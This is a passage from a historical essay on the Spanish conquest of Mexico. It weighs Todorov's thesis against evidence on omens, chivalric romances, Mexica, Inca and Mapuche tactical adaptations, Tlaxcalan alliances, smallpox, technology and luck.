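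Other Spaniards had visions during the siege. Aguilar recalled a soldier who ran out of the church at midnight shouting that dead men and severed heads, including his own, were jumping inside. Sentries saw heads and legs falling into the canal. Olivier looked for European models and found dances of death and talking skulls, but no hopping body parts. Nahuas, however, told of a skull that chased people at night, a form of the god Tezcatlipoca, and of performers who seemed to cut themselves to pieces and reassemble themselves. Olivier suggests that such performers staged the apparitions to terrify the garrison.

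If Olivier is right, the Mexica were manipulating Spaniards through their fears, which Todorov thought only Cortés did. But men besieged in a building with real corpses outside hardly needed a performance to frighten them. Olivier's wider argument against contrasting rational Renaissance Spaniards with Indians of a "magical" mentality does not depend on this claim, because the case of Botello is enough to damage that contrast. He also points out that divination in Mesopotamia, China and Greece encouraged careful observation and the search for laws, and so helped to produce science.

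### Amadís and the golden cities

Díaz writes that when the Spaniards first saw the towns on the lake in November 1519, they said it was like the enchantments in the book of Amadís, and some asked whether they were dreaming. *Amadís of Gaul*, in print by 1508, was the most popular of the romances of chivalry, long novels about knights, giants and enchanted islands. In *Books of the Brave* (1949), the American scholar Irving Leonard argued that such books gave the conquistadors an appetite for marvels and helped send them in search of Amazons and golden cities. He used ships' registers and notaries' papers in Seville, Mexico and Lima to show that booksellers kept sending romances to the colonies after the Crown banned the trade in 1531.

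Most of the lists Leonard found date from after 1575, so they are evidence of what colonists read two generations after Cortés. For the conquest itself, he relied largely on remarks like Díaz's. Díaz was writing some forty years later for readers who knew *Amadís* but had never seen Mexico, and the comparison gave them an idea of the view. Elsewhere Díaz says he left out many of the daily fights in the siege because they would look like something from those books, so he evidently knew the difference between a romance and a report.

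California is Leonard's best example of a romance giving a place its name. In the sequel to *Amadís*, from about 1510, it is an island near the earthly paradise where black women warriors live without men and gold is the only metal. By about 1540 Spaniards were using the name for the peninsula that Cortés had reached in 1535. He had written to the king in 1524 about reports of an island of women, rich in pearls and gold. But he also wanted the pearls themselves and a route to the Spice Islands, and would probably have sent ships up that coast even if nobody had ever written about Amazons.

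In 1518 Velázquez ordered Cortés to find out about people with huge ears, people with dogs' faces, and the Amazons. These orders come closer to showing that belief in marvels guided a decision. The creatures came from ancient and medieval geography more than from novels, and Columbus had also expected to meet some of them. Cortés does not seem to have spent any time looking for them during the conquest.

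Legends had more influence on where later expeditions went. In a Portuguese story, seven bishops had fled the Moors and founded seven cities across the ocean. In 1539 a friar, Marcos de Niza, reported that he had seen one of the Seven Cities of Cíbola, north of Mexico, and that it was larger than Mexico City. Francisco Vázquez de Coronado marched there the next year with more than three hundred Spaniards and over a thousand indigenous allies, and found a Zuni town of stone and mud. A captive from the plains, whom the Spaniards called the Turk, then told them about the riches of Quivira and led them hundreds of miles to villages of grass houses in what is now Kansas. Before they strangled him, he said that the people of the town of Pecos, who wanted to be rid of the Spaniards, had asked him to get them lost on the plains. A confession in those circumstances is doubtful, but if it was true,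 the Turk had worked out what the Spaniards wanted to hear and used it against them with as much skill as Cortés ever showed.

Coronado's investors mistakenly expected to find another enormously rich capital, but this was a reasonable guess even without the influence of chivalric romances, because Spaniards had found two, Tenochtitlan and Cuzco, within fifteen years. Romances helped veterans of the war of 1519–21 describe it, but there is little sign that they guided decisions during the war.

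### Four mistakes and what they cost

Alvarado's attack on the festival of Toxcatl in May 1520 was the most damaging misreading of a ritual by either side. The festival honoured Tezcatlipoca, and the Mexica had asked permission to hold it. Alvarado, who had perhaps a hundred Spaniards with him, heard from Tlaxcalans that the Mexica would attack once the dancing was over. According to Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, a soldier who later testified against him, Alvarado then tortured captives until they confirmed it. His men blocked the exits from the courtyard and killed the dancers. There may have been a plot, but the dancers were unarmed nobles whom Moctezuma might still have restrained, and killing them made a rising certain. Díaz says that Cortés angrily told Alvarado the attack was a great blunder.

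Cortés then blundered too. He had seen from the start that the Mexica could trap him in the city by raising the bridges, and had built four small ships on the lake as a way out. By June 1520 the Mexica had burned them. He still led more than a thousand men back in along a causeway, through streets that were almost empty. Díaz reports that he refused to see Moctezuma and called him a dog. He released a captive lord to get the market reopened. Spanish accounts identify the man as Moctezuma's brother Cuitlahuac, who took command of the war. Within a week Cortés was fleeing along another causeway, and hundreds of Spaniards died. Overconfidence is probably the best explanation, since he had just beaten Narváez and seems to have believed his own stories about how the Mexica revered him.

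The failed catapult was a much smaller mistake, which wasted a few days' work near the end of the siege. Cortés had also intended it as a display. He wrote to the king that his allies pointed to it and told the Mexica that it would kill them all. He hoped that fear alone would make them surrender, but they did not, and he covered up the failure by pretending that he had held back out of pity. Cortés designed this sign to influence people, in his third year of dealing with the Mexica, and it had no effect on them.

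In October 1524 Cortés left Mexico City to punish Cristóbal de Olid, a captain who had rebelled against him in Honduras. He had already sent a fleet, but he decided to go himself, overland through the swamps and forests at the base of the Yucatán peninsula. He took a few hundred Spaniards, about three thousand Nahuas and the captive rulers of the former Aztec empire, and navigated with a compass and a map that local lords had painted for him on cloth. Many of the party starved, and other Spaniards had killed Olid before Cortés arrived.

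On the way Cortés hanged Cuauhtemoc and Tetlepanquetzal, the ruler of Tlacopan, for plotting against him. An informer had brought him the names in a painted document, but the surviving lords did not know this and thought he had learned them from the compass, a belief he encouraged. Olivier explains their reaction by the Nahua use of mirrors for divination, and thinks Cortés had unknowingly become the owner of Tezcatlipoca's mirror. The episode fits Todorov's account of Cortés exploiting other people's beliefs very well. But that skill was of little use on this journey, where his main problems were hunger, mud and the officials he had left behind.

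Díaz says that one of those officials, Gonzalo de Salazar, rode with Cortés at first and sang to him that they should turn back, because he had seen a bad sign that morning. Cortés sang in reply that his "nephew" should go on and not believe in omens. Salazar soon returned to Mexico City, where he and a colleague announced that Cortés was dead, held a funeral and seized his property. Cortés got back to the city in June 1526. A royal judge took the government from him within weeks, and he never recovered it.

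### Resting the case on Cortés

Todorov can answer much of this. He says outright that Columbus was not a modern man, and that a medieval trait, the dream of a crusade, led him to begin the modern age. His theory can also accommodate Botello, the Requerimiento and the Seven Cities, because it depends on Cortés, who gathered information, ignored bad omens and won. Grützmacher suspects that Todorov made Columbus more archaic than he was so that Cortés would stand out against him.

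This answer preserves the portrait of Cortés but undermines the theory, which Todorov meant to explain why one civilisation defeated another. If Columbus, Botello and the men who wanted to turn back in Tlaxcala all belong with the Aztecs, the theory describes only one unusual commander, and even he misjudged his situation when he returned to Tenochtitlan in June 1520 and when he marched into the forest in 1524.

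Paz objected that the conquistadors were sincere Christians. Todorov allowed that Cortés's wish to spread the faith was one of his more "archaic" traits, but held that in practice religion had become a means of conquest. Both could be right, since Cortés may have believed in God's favour and still used that belief to keep his men moving. Grützmacher notes that faith helped the Spaniards endure their defeats. If so, attention to the divine was an advantage in war, at least for people who were confident that God was on their side.

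None of this shows that the two sides were equally attached to signs and set forms. The Mexica may well have consulted diviners more often, and through official channels, while Botello was one soldier with a doubtful reputation. Nobody can count how often each side sought such advice, particularly since Cortés left Botello out of his letter. Hugh Thomas, in the history that Wood reviews, still sees the Mexica as trapped by a rigid culture, but he compares their fall to that of France in 1940, when an army devoted to routine lost to a more flexible one. Nobody attributes that defeat to a French inability to communicate with people. Wood asks why Cortés's culture should have freed him while the Mexica's hampered them. Part of the answer may be that Cortés could recover from his mistakes. Unlike the besieged Mexica, he had Tlaxcala to retreat to after the worst of them, and ships arriving on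 the coast.

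## How indigenous fighters adapted to horses, steel and ships

The besieged Mexica had no refuge and no ships coming to help them, but they changed their methods repeatedly between the Noche Triste and the fall of the city. This is a problem for Todorov's view that the Aztecs were bad at improvising. No Mexica custom covered a cavalry charge or a sailing ship with a cannon in its bow. How the Mexica responded to them in 1520 and 1521 is more direct evidence about improvisation than the chroniclers' accounts of Moctezuma's mood, because thousands of fighters on both sides saw it. The Incas and the Mapuche of southern Chile faced the same weapons and had longer to adapt to them.

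### The siege of Tenochtitlan

Indigenous fighters used some of their existing tactics against the Spaniards. In September 1519, before Tlaxcala changed sides, Spanish fire drove back a Tlaxcalan assault, and the Spaniards chased the fleeing men into an ambush. According to HistoryNet, they escaped with one dead, fifteen wounded and four or five more horses lost. Feigned retreats were standard in Mexican warfare, so the Tlaxcalans only had to notice that they also worked against Spaniards. The Mexica used them too, and added other methods that were useful only against the Spaniards.

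| Spanish advantage | Mexica response | When | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalry on firm ground | Long lances tipped with captured sword blades | By April 1521 | Wounded horses and riders, but seldom stopped a charge |
| Cavalry in the city | Broken bridges; later, boulders strewn over the main square and dry-stone walls across streets | June 1520; July 1521 | Kept horses from galloping until the besiegers filled the gaps and cleared the ground |
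| Cannon, muskets and crossbows | Zigzagging, lying flat, wooden screens on canoes | May and June 1521 | Reduced losses, but could not silence the guns |
| Brigantines | Sharpened stakes under the water, decoy canoes, ambushes from the reeds | June 1521 | Trapped several ships over about a month |
| Fortified camps on the causeways | Gaps reopened every night, hidden pits, attacks in the dark | June 1521 | Wore the Spaniards down and helped defeat them on 30 June |

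In *The Discovery and Conquest of Mexico*, Díaz del Castillo describes a new kind of lance used against the Spaniards at Xochimilco, a lakeside town that Cortés attacked in April 1521. Warriors had made the lances from swords that the Spaniards lost in the Noche Triste, and they stood with the points levelled to meet a charge. They wounded four horsemen. Cortés's horse went down, and the Mexica held Cortés until some Tlaxcalans and a soldier named Cristóbal de Olea cut him free. A charge works largely because people run from it, so standing still was a good response, but the Mexica could make only as many of these lances as they had captured blades.

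Water was a better defence. In January 1521 Cortés attacked Iztapalapa, a town built half on land and half in the lake. The defenders fought on dry ground for a while, then fled to their canoes and let the Spaniards settle into the houses for the night. After dark the defenders broke open a causeway and the canals, and the lake rushed in. Díaz thought everyone would have drowned if some Texcocan chiefs with the Spaniards had not shouted a warning. Two Tlaxcalans drowned, and the water spoiled the gunpowder. At dawn fresh Mexica battalions were waiting on the shore. The Spaniards beat them off and went back to Texcoco, "half ashamed" at being tricked.

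The American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico* grants that the Mexica had learned to modify their tactics, but says they were not prepared for the brigantines. They lost the first battle badly on 31 May, when the wind rose and the ships ran down about five hundred canoes that had stopped two crossbow shots away. But the Mexica already knew something about sailing vessels, having burned the four that Cortés built on the lake in 1520. Cortés mentions that until 1 June his ships had not dared to follow the canoes in among the houses, because of shallows and stakes, so the Mexica must have had some stakes in place by the first day of fighting on the lake. The city's winding canals helped them too. In Lockhart's translation, *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 30*, the Spaniards look for straight, deep canals, find that most canals wind, and force only two ships in.

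Within about three weeks, if Díaz has the order of events right, the Mexica had set a trap for the ships. Pairs of brigantines were cruising at night to intercept food and water. The Mexica hid thirty large canoes in a reed bed, drove stakes into the lake bed nearby, and sent out two or three small canoes covered with branches, as though carrying supplies. Two ships gave chase and stuck on the stakes. One captain died there, another died of his wounds three days later, and the Mexica took his ship. *Burying the White Gods* says they captured both. To plan this, someone in the city had to work out what the patrols were looking for and how a crew would react on seeing it. Todorov credited Cortés with this sort of understanding and thought the Aztecs lacked it.

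The fighting on the causeways followed a daily pattern. The Spaniards captured gaps, filled them in and went back to camp, and by morning the Mexica had dug them out again. Cortés told the king that he could not camp in the middle of the city or spare exhausted men to guard the gaps overnight. On 23 June the Mexica used this pattern against Pedro de Alvarado's division. They cut a wide channel, dug pits under most of it and left one safe crossing, which they used to retreat. Once the Spaniards had followed, canoes filled the crossing, so the only way back was through the pits. Stakes kept the brigantines from helping. The Mexica carried off five Spaniards alive. Several men had hold of Díaz, and he only just got an arm free.

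The Mexica also adapted to Spanish guns. According to the Nahuatl account, once they could "see and judge how the guns hit", they stopped moving in straight lines, and they threw themselves on the ground when they saw that a big gun was about to fire. In Lockhart's translation, *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 34* describes warriors lying hidden against the ground until their captains gave the cry to attack, then rushing at the Spaniards at close quarters, where cannon were of little use. Walls protected them less well, since four shots brought down the one at Xoloco.

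The Mexica attacked Cortés's camp at midnight on 31 May. He wrote that they had never done this before, which can't be quite right, because they had fought him in the dark during the Noche Triste, and at Xochimilco in April Díaz had stood guard while canoes approached with muffled paddles. Perhaps Cortés meant that they had never attacked a prepared camp at night. In late June, Cuauhtemoc sent troops against all three Spanish camps at once before dawn, when the sentries were sleepiest and the ships could not steer between the stakes.

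Most of these details come from Cortés and Díaz, who both had reasons to make the Mexica seem formidable. A cunning enemy made their victory more impressive and their defeats easier to excuse. When Cortés explains the disaster of 30 June, he says the Mexica had deliberately made the causeway behind him narrow and level with the water. Book 12 of the Florentine Codex is a useful check, although it gives warriors from Tlatelolco the most flattering roles. Cortés admits that his men abandoned a cannon in the main square. In Lockhart's translation, *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 31*, they leave it on the round stone used for gladiatorial sacrifice, and warriors drag it off and throw it in the lake. The two sides also give similar accounts of Mexica warriors rushing Spaniards from hiding. The pits have less support outside the Spanish accounts, but Díaz had fallen into one.

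### Custom, and who learned faster

What the Mexica did each evening gives some support to the view that custom held them back. Cortés says they followed his rearguard down the street every time he withdrew, although they knew how many men they lost when his horsemen turned and speared the leading pursuers. In July he began to exploit this deliberately. He hid foot soldiers in the houses, had the cavalry pretend to flee, and caught some of the pursuers nearly every afternoon for five or six days. The Mexica knew this trick well enough to use it themselves. They may have been too proud to let an enemy withdraw unchallenged, or they may have needed to win back the gaps before dark, but either way they kept losing men. Their wish to take Cortés alive did them more harm, since it twice gave his men time to rescue him.

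Command was another weakness. *Aztec Tactics* notes that the Spaniards won an open battle at Otumba in July 1520, shortly after the Noche Triste, by riding at the Mexica commander, whose great standard made him easy to find. His army broke up when he fell. Cuauhtemoc avoided this mistake during the siege, calling in troops by signals from the top of the temple at Tlatelolco and by sounding a horn.

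The Spaniards were not obviously quicker learners. Cortés went to Alvarado's camp to reprimand him for the defeat of 23 June, when Alvarado's men had run ahead across an unfilled gap. A week later Cortés's own men ran ahead across a gap twice as deep as a man's height, which they had stuffed with loose timber and reeds, and the Mexica caught them there as they fled back. Around 20 June Alvarado's men were already levelling houses as they advanced, but Cortés did not adopt the method for the whole army until mid-July. Meanwhile, his crews discovered they could break the stakes by rowing at them from a distance with the sails up.

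Some of the besiegers' best ideas were also indigenous. Díaz credits the Texcocan prince Ixtlilxochitl with advising Cortés to stop attacking after 30 June and let hunger and thirst weaken the defenders. Many of the soldiers had thought of it too, Díaz adds, but "did not wish to wait so long a time". Labourers from the allied towns then filled in the canals with their own hoes. One Spaniard, Rodrigo de Castañeda, adopted indigenous ways of fighting. He wore a device of quetzal feathers in battle, and the Nahuatl text calls him Xicotencatl, a name from the ruling family of Tlaxcala. Lockhart's notes to the text say that Castañeda taunted his enemies in the proper Mexican style.

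### What could be copied in a year

The Mexica captured nearly every kind of Spanish weapon, but only those that needed nothing else from Spain were useful to them. Sword blades worked well when mounted on Mexica shafts, but crossbows were harder to use. After 30 June the Mexica made five captured crossbowmen load their weapons and show them how to shoot. Díaz did not know whether the prisoners or their captors then shot at the Spanish, but none of the bolts hit anyone. Prisoners who expected to be sacrificed had little reason to teach well, and the Mexica had less than two weeks to learn.

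Indigenous craftsmen could copy parts quickly. Before the siege, Cortés gave towns near Texcoco some Spanish arrowheads as samples, and in eight days they made him more than fifty thousand in copper, which Díaz thought better than the originals. But the brigantines required materials and skills that local craftsmen lacked. Tlaxcalans helped cut the timbers, and a thousand porters carried up from the coast the iron bolts, anchors, sails, rigging and cables that the Spaniards had stripped from their old ships. Nobody in the area knew how to extract pitch for caulking, so Cortés sent four sailors into the pine woods to make it. The Mexica had carpenters who could have built a similar hull, but they had no ironwork or canvas to finish it with, and no sailors.

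Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal. Mexico had the ingredients, and after the siege Cortés's men got sulphur from the volcano Popocatépetl. But the Mexica lacked the recipe, and they were unlikely to work it out by looking at the powder. Iron would have been harder still to make. The smiths of central Mexico worked gold and copper, but smelting iron ore takes different furnaces and methods, which people in Eurasia had taken many centuries to develop.

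The Mexica had too little time to breed horses for the war. A mare carries a foal for eleven months, and the foal cannot carry a rider for about another three years. If the Mexica had kept a mare and a stallion from the Noche Triste and bred them at once, the first foal would have been ready to ride in 1524. They could have ridden captured horses sooner, but they would have had to learn during the war. Instead, they killed the horses they captured. In Lockhart's translation of another chapter, the heads of four horses hang on the skull rack beneath those of the fifty-three Spaniards.

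The Mexica could devise a new tactic in days or weeks, but they still lost because each tactic countered only what the Spaniards were doing at that moment, and the Spaniards could replace what they lost. In July 1521, when the besiegers were short of powder and crossbows, a ship belonging to the explorer Juan Ponce de León arrived at Veracruz with both. The Mexica could do nothing on the lake to interrupt that supply, and by then they were drinking brackish water and eating roots and bark.

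### Peru: four years to prepare

The Incas had longer to adapt. In November 1533, a year after Cajamarca, they attacked a party of horsemen climbing the steep slope of Vilcaconga, near Cuzco, on tired horses, and killed five of the riders. In 1534 the general Rumiñahui dug pits lined with stakes to trap the cavalry invading what is now Ecuador. So when Manco Inca rebelled in 1536, Inca commanders already knew a good deal about the limitations of horses.

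Manco's army trapped about 190 Spaniards and a larger number of their Andean allies in Cuzco. His slingers shot red-hot stones into the thatched roofs and burned most of the city. His men flooded the surrounding fields to bog down the horses, blocked the streets, and threw bolas, stones joined by cords that wrapped around a horse's legs. The Spaniards relieved the pressure by storming Sacsayhuaman, the fortress above the city, where Francisco Pizarro's brother Juan was fatally wounded. Pedro Pizarro, a cousin who was in Cuzco, remembered that the captain of the last tower fought in a Spanish helmet with a Spanish sword, and jumped to his death when he could no longer hold the tower. Manco's army then began to shrink because most of his soldiers were farmers who had to go home to plant.

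In the central highlands, Manco Inca's general Quizo Yupanqui found a better way to fight the columns that Francisco Pizarro was sending from Lima to relieve Cuzco. His troops let a column enter a gorge, blocked the way out and rolled boulders down on it. In a few months they destroyed or crippled four columns and killed well over a hundred Spaniards, nearly as many as had captured Atahualpa.

Manco then ordered Quizo to take Lima. The city was a sensible target because Spanish reinforcements landed there, but it stands on a flat coastal plain. Quizo attacked at the head of his captains, and the cavalry killed him and many of them in a single charge. As at Otumba, the army broke up after its commander died. Custom probably did matter here, but it is hard to see how any infantry without pikes or guns could have taken the city over open ground.

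The Incas also began to use Spanish equipment. At Ollantaytambo, where Manco had withdrawn, Hernando Pizarro attacked with about a hundred Spaniards, and Manco's men turned a river onto the plain until the water reached the horses' girths. Spaniards saw Manco directing the defence on horseback, lance in hand. By 1539 his men also had captured harquebuses and some powder, but they lacked the brief instruction needed to load the guns properly. When they fired on an expedition into Vilcabamba that year, Pedro Pizarro says, the balls dropped to the ground just beyond the muzzle because the men did not know how to ram the charge home.

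### Chile: two generations

Spaniards captured Lautaro, a Mapuche, when he was a boy, and he served for some years as a groom to Pedro de Valdivia, the conqueror of Chile, before he escaped. As a groom, he would have learned how soon a horse in armour tires. At Tucapel, in December 1553, the Mapuche attacked Valdivia in relays. When the horsemen broke one squadron, it fell back into rough ground and a fresh one took its place, until the horses could no longer charge. The Mapuche killed Valdivia and every Spaniard with him, about fifty men. Two months later they defeated his successor at Marihueñu, where they pulled riders out of the saddle with nooses on long poles. The Spaniards then abandoned the town of Concepción.

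The evidence for the relays is second-hand. No Spaniard survived Tucapel, so the chroniclers depended on indigenous auxiliaries who had escaped. The most famous account of Lautaro is an epic poem, *La Araucana*, by Alonso de Ercilla, a Spanish officer who made heroes of the Mapuche. Portraying Lautaro as brilliant also made the governor's death less embarrassing for the Spaniards. The tactic is still quite believable, because Díaz saw the Mexica relieve their squadrons in June 1521 and could tell the new ones by their insignia. The result is not in doubt, since the Spaniards would hardly have invented the loss of their own governor and a town.

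Spaniards killed Lautaro in a surprise attack on his camp at dawn in 1557, but the Mapuche went on adapting. They took horses in raids and bred them on good grassland, and by the 1580s many fought on horseback. They made their saddles lighter than the Spanish ones and sometimes carried a foot soldier behind each rider. In December 1598 they surprised and killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, at Curalaba. He had captured Túpac Amaru, the last independent Inca ruler, in Peru in 1572. In the six years after Curalaba, the Spaniards lost or abandoned all seven of their towns south of the Biobío River.

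The Mapuche held out partly because they had horses, but also because Chile was a poor colony far from Spain and they had no single ruler for the Spaniards to seize. They had more than forty years between Valdivia's arrival in their country and Curalaba to breed many generations of horses and raise children who could ride. They still had to capture or trade for their iron, and they made little use of guns because they could not make powder.

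## How much alliances, disease, technology and chance explain

The Mapuche had two generations to breed horses, while the Mexica had about eleven months between driving the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and the start of the siege. In those months smallpox killed the Mexica ruler, Texcoco joined the Spaniards, and ten ships brought them men, horses and gunpowder. If events like these are enough to explain the fall of the city, there is little left for a Spanish advantage in thinking or communicating to explain, except perhaps Cortés's skill as a diplomat.

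### Why Tlaxcala fought and then joined

Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces, each with its own king, and the two strongest were rivals. Tizatlan controlled the army, and its blind old king left most of his power to his son, the general Xicotencatl the Younger. Ocotelolco, ruled by Maxixcatzin, had the main market. Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, argues that Xicotencatl the Younger and Maxixcatzin each tended to oppose whatever the other proposed, and that their rivalry explains Tlaxcala's conduct better than any feeling about Spaniards.

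Hassig suspects that in September 1519 the four kings had not yet agreed to fight. They put a few armed men in Cortés's path, with a large force hidden behind them, perhaps to see what he would do. The Spaniards chased the men into the ambush, which started the war Xicotencatl wanted. By the end of it, by Hassig's figures, Cortés had about 250 Spaniards, not all of them fit, and ten wounded horses. He could not easily withdraw, because his allies on the coast might have turned on him for failing to protect himself.

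Tlaxcala was winning when its council decided to stop fighting. Hassig gives several reasons. Its losses were heavy, and a few Spaniards would be very useful alongside a large army because they could break up enemy formations. Xicotencatl would also have received the credit for a victory. The council told him four times to make peace, and he gave in only after the troops of Ocotelolco and of the allied city of Huexotzinco had left him.

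In *Burying the White Gods*, Townsend gives more weight to Cortés's burning of villages. His horsemen could reach women and children faster than the Tlaxcalan army could protect them. The two explanations are compatible, since an army can wear down its enemy while the people behind it lose their homes. Hassig's version relies heavily on Díaz, who wrote decades later, and on inferring motives from who gained. But on either account, the Tlaxcalans acted on what they had seen the Spaniards do in battle, and Cortés's powers of persuasion had little to do with it.

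### Who was using whom

Cortés went next to Cholula, which had switched its alliance from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs only a year or two before. Hassig points out that the city was not on the way to Tenochtitlan. He doubts that an Aztec army could have arrived in time for the ambush the Spaniards claimed to have uncovered, and thinks the Tlaxcalans wanted the massacre that followed. It put a friendlier ruler in charge of a hostile city a day's march from Tlaxcala and tested whether the Spaniards could be trusted. Maxixcatzin, whose family had ties in Cholula, gained the most.

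No source records such a plan. Cortés wrote that the Tlaxcalans warned him not to go to Cholula, while Moctezuma's envoys urged him to go. A warning that the Cholulans were treacherous could still have helped cause the attack, but Hassig's reading is a good guess that remains unproven.

The evidence is better for the summer of 1520, when the survivors of the Noche Triste reached Tlaxcala. Its kings renewed the alliance in return for larger concessions, including lordship over Cholula, Huexotzinco and Tepeaca. Cortés's first campaign after his defeat was against Tepeaca. The attack suited him because the town lay near his road to the coast, but it also served his hosts, who had asked for the town.

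Gómara reported that 60,000 men came from Tlaxcala for the siege. Cortés wrote that in its last days he had some nine hundred Spaniards and more than 150,000 allies. He had reason to exaggerate the number of allies, because he was explaining why he could not stop them from killing civilians. Even the lowest modern estimate, 50,000, gives more than fifty allies for every Spaniard. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcalans also supplied food, a refuge and knowledge of the country and its ways of fighting.

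Dyck reports that Matthew Restall now regards even the phrase "native allies" as too centred on Spain, because local leaders often made the alliances. Dyck also reports Stefan Rinke's view that the fall of Tenochtitlan was the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. Hassig agrees that indigenous rulers drew the Spaniards into their existing quarrels, but adds that these rulers found out too late that Cortés had other aims.

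Carballo attributes their mistake to how Mexican empires ruled. These empires took tribute and left local government alone, so an ally of the winner could expect to go on much as before. Spain was building an empire that ruled directly, which the Tlaxcalans could not have known from anything they had seen in Mexico. They still kept partial self-government as an "Indian Republic" through the sixteenth century. The University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes two surviving leaves of a painted book in which they asked the Crown to excuse them from tribute in return for their military help.

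### Smallpox

Smallpox arrived in the spring of 1520 with Narváez's fleet. In *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, McCaa (1994) draws attention to a report that most historians had missed, written that August by Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a judge who sailed with the fleet. He blamed the indigenous Cubans on board, whereas most later chroniclers blamed an African slave. The disease moved slowly inland and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. According to Book 12 of the Florentine Codex, it lasted sixty days there and then moved towards Chalco.

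Smallpox cannot explain why Tlaxcala changed sides or why Moctezuma let the Spaniards in, because it had not yet reached central Mexico. It reached the capital only after the Mexica had driven the Spaniards out, and it was gone about five months before the siege. The medical review *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls smallpox "the pivotal factor" in Cortés's victory but places the outbreak during the siege. Another, *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes*, reports the common assumption that smallpox did more than any Spanish strategy to defeat the city. Yet the survivors, who could no longer catch the disease, held out for almost three months.

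Nobody knows how many people died in the Mexican smallpox epidemic. The historian Francis Brooks argued that it was mild, like those in Europe at the time. McCaa rejected this after examining Brooks's five main sources and many others. Smallpox in Europe mostly struck children, because nearly all adults had already had it, but in Mexico it struck people of every age at once.

| Source | Share of the population that died |
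|---|---|
| Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, conquistador, early 1540s | More than a quarter |
| Motolinía, *Memoriales* | Half in some provinces, a little less in others |
| *Historia*, a careless abridgement of Motolinía's work | More than half in most provinces |
| McCaa | Between a tenth and a half, perhaps near the middle |

Estimates of how many people died are less reliable than estimates of the share of the population that died. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, put deaths in the smallpox epidemic of 1519–1520 at five to eight million. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* gives the same range and describes it as a fifth to a third of a population of 25 million. But estimates of the population in 1519 run from 4.5 million to 30 million, and the lowest is smaller than even the low estimate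 of deaths. Acuna-Soto and colleagues also estimate that the epidemics of 1545 and 1576 killed another seven to seventeen million. Those deaths explain much about colonial Mexico, but they came too late to explain the Spanish victory in 1521.

Smallpox killed the Spaniards' allies too. Maxixcatzin died of it, as did lords of Chalco. Townsend therefore treats it as a minor cause of the Aztec defeat, but a disease that strikes both sides equally can still favor one of them. A new Mexica ruler normally showed his strength by campaigning against subject towns. Cuitlahuac died after eighty days in office, and his successor, Cuauhtemoc, had no time for such a campaign before Cortés returned to the valley. Meanwhile, lords who had lost their rulers asked Cortés to approve new ones. Most Spaniards were immune, so the epidemic also made them a larger share of the healthy fighting men.

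Part of the harm came from inexperience with smallpox. Whole households fell ill together, leaving nobody to bring food or water, and Book 12 says that many people starved. McCaa cites an epidemic of 1898–99 in which 6 per cent of the Hopi patients who accepted nursing died, compared with a death rate of 74 per cent in a settlement that refused it. Spaniards knew how to nurse smallpox because they had grown up with it. By the 1580s a writer from Texcoco reported that his people had also learned how to nurse it.

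### Ships, steel and horses

Townsend agrees that Cortés needed his allies, and argues that Spanish technology kept them on his side. The Mexica offered a year's relief from tribute to towns that stayed loyal, but Spanish lancers on horseback could arrive the next morning. When one group of towns received envoys from Tenochtitlan, Cortés burned the towns, and their leaders came to beg forgiveness. He wrote that the Mexica would not have feared his allies if the Spaniards had not been with them.

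She thinks ships mattered more than any weapon. Soon after the Noche Triste, Cortés sent treasure overseas to buy horses and arms, and he built forts along the road to the sea before he attacked the capital. By the muster of April 1521 he had nearly six times as many horsemen as on his first march inland, along with eighteen guns and ten hundredweight of powder. A lord near the lake who was deciding which side to join could see that the Spaniards had lost hundreds of men and replaced them within a year.

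Many of the allies went home after the disaster of 30 June 1521. In the usual story, they came back when the Mexica priests' promise of victory within eight days failed. Townsend points out that Cortés reports the arrival of a ship with powder and crossbows, and in the next sentence says that all the surrounding lands had come over to him. This is thin evidence that the supplies brought the allies back, since Cortés may only have been moving on to his next piece of news. Another possible reason in his account is that, in the days after the defeat, he sent two columns of about a hundred Spaniards each to help allied towns near Cuernavaca and among the Otomí, because he thought a refusal would look like weakness. Hassig says that support in Mesoamerican wars normally rose and fell with the fighting, so the allies may have needed no special reason to return once the Mexica failed to follow up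 their success.

In a 1995 article on why the Aztecs fell, the military historian George Raudzens tested the case for superior weapons and found it unconvincing. In a later article, he argued that Europeans owed their early colonies more to transport than to any advantage in combat. Restall doubts that guns and horses did much, because the Spaniards had so few of them. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, however, he counts steel among the main causes, after disease and native disunity. Macmillan's *The Fall of the Aztecs*, a textbook account, says flatly that technology did not defeat the Mexica. *Aztec Tactics*, by contrast, treats cavalry and Spanish infantry tactics as critical.

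Much of this disagreement disappears if technology means ships as well as guns. Raudzens and Townsend both consider shipping very important. Weapons alone did not decide the war, since Cortés had more than a thousand well-armed Spaniards in June 1520 and lost most of them in a few days. But the Tlaxcalans would have had little reason to recruit such a small force if it had lacked steel and horses. They could learn the value of those advantages by fighting the Spaniards.

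### Luck in Mexico and Peru

Narváez's fleet supplied Cortés with men and horses and brought smallpox. But its arrival also drew Cortés away from Tenochtitlan just before the massacre at Toxcatl, and many of the new men died on the causeway weeks later. It is hard to say whether Cortés would have done better or worse if Narváez had stayed in Cuba.

The ships that followed are a clearer case of luck. Townsend attributes their arrival to the news of Mexico that Cortés had sent out in 1519. That may account for some, but Díaz recalled that several had not been meant for Cortés. Two came from Cuba with supplies for Narváez, whom Governor Velázquez still believed to be in command. Others belonged to the governor of Jamaica, whose attempt to found a colony further up the coast had failed. Cortés could not have counted on any particular ship, but with so many Spaniards in the Caribbean investing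 in expeditions, it was fairly likely that one would arrive.

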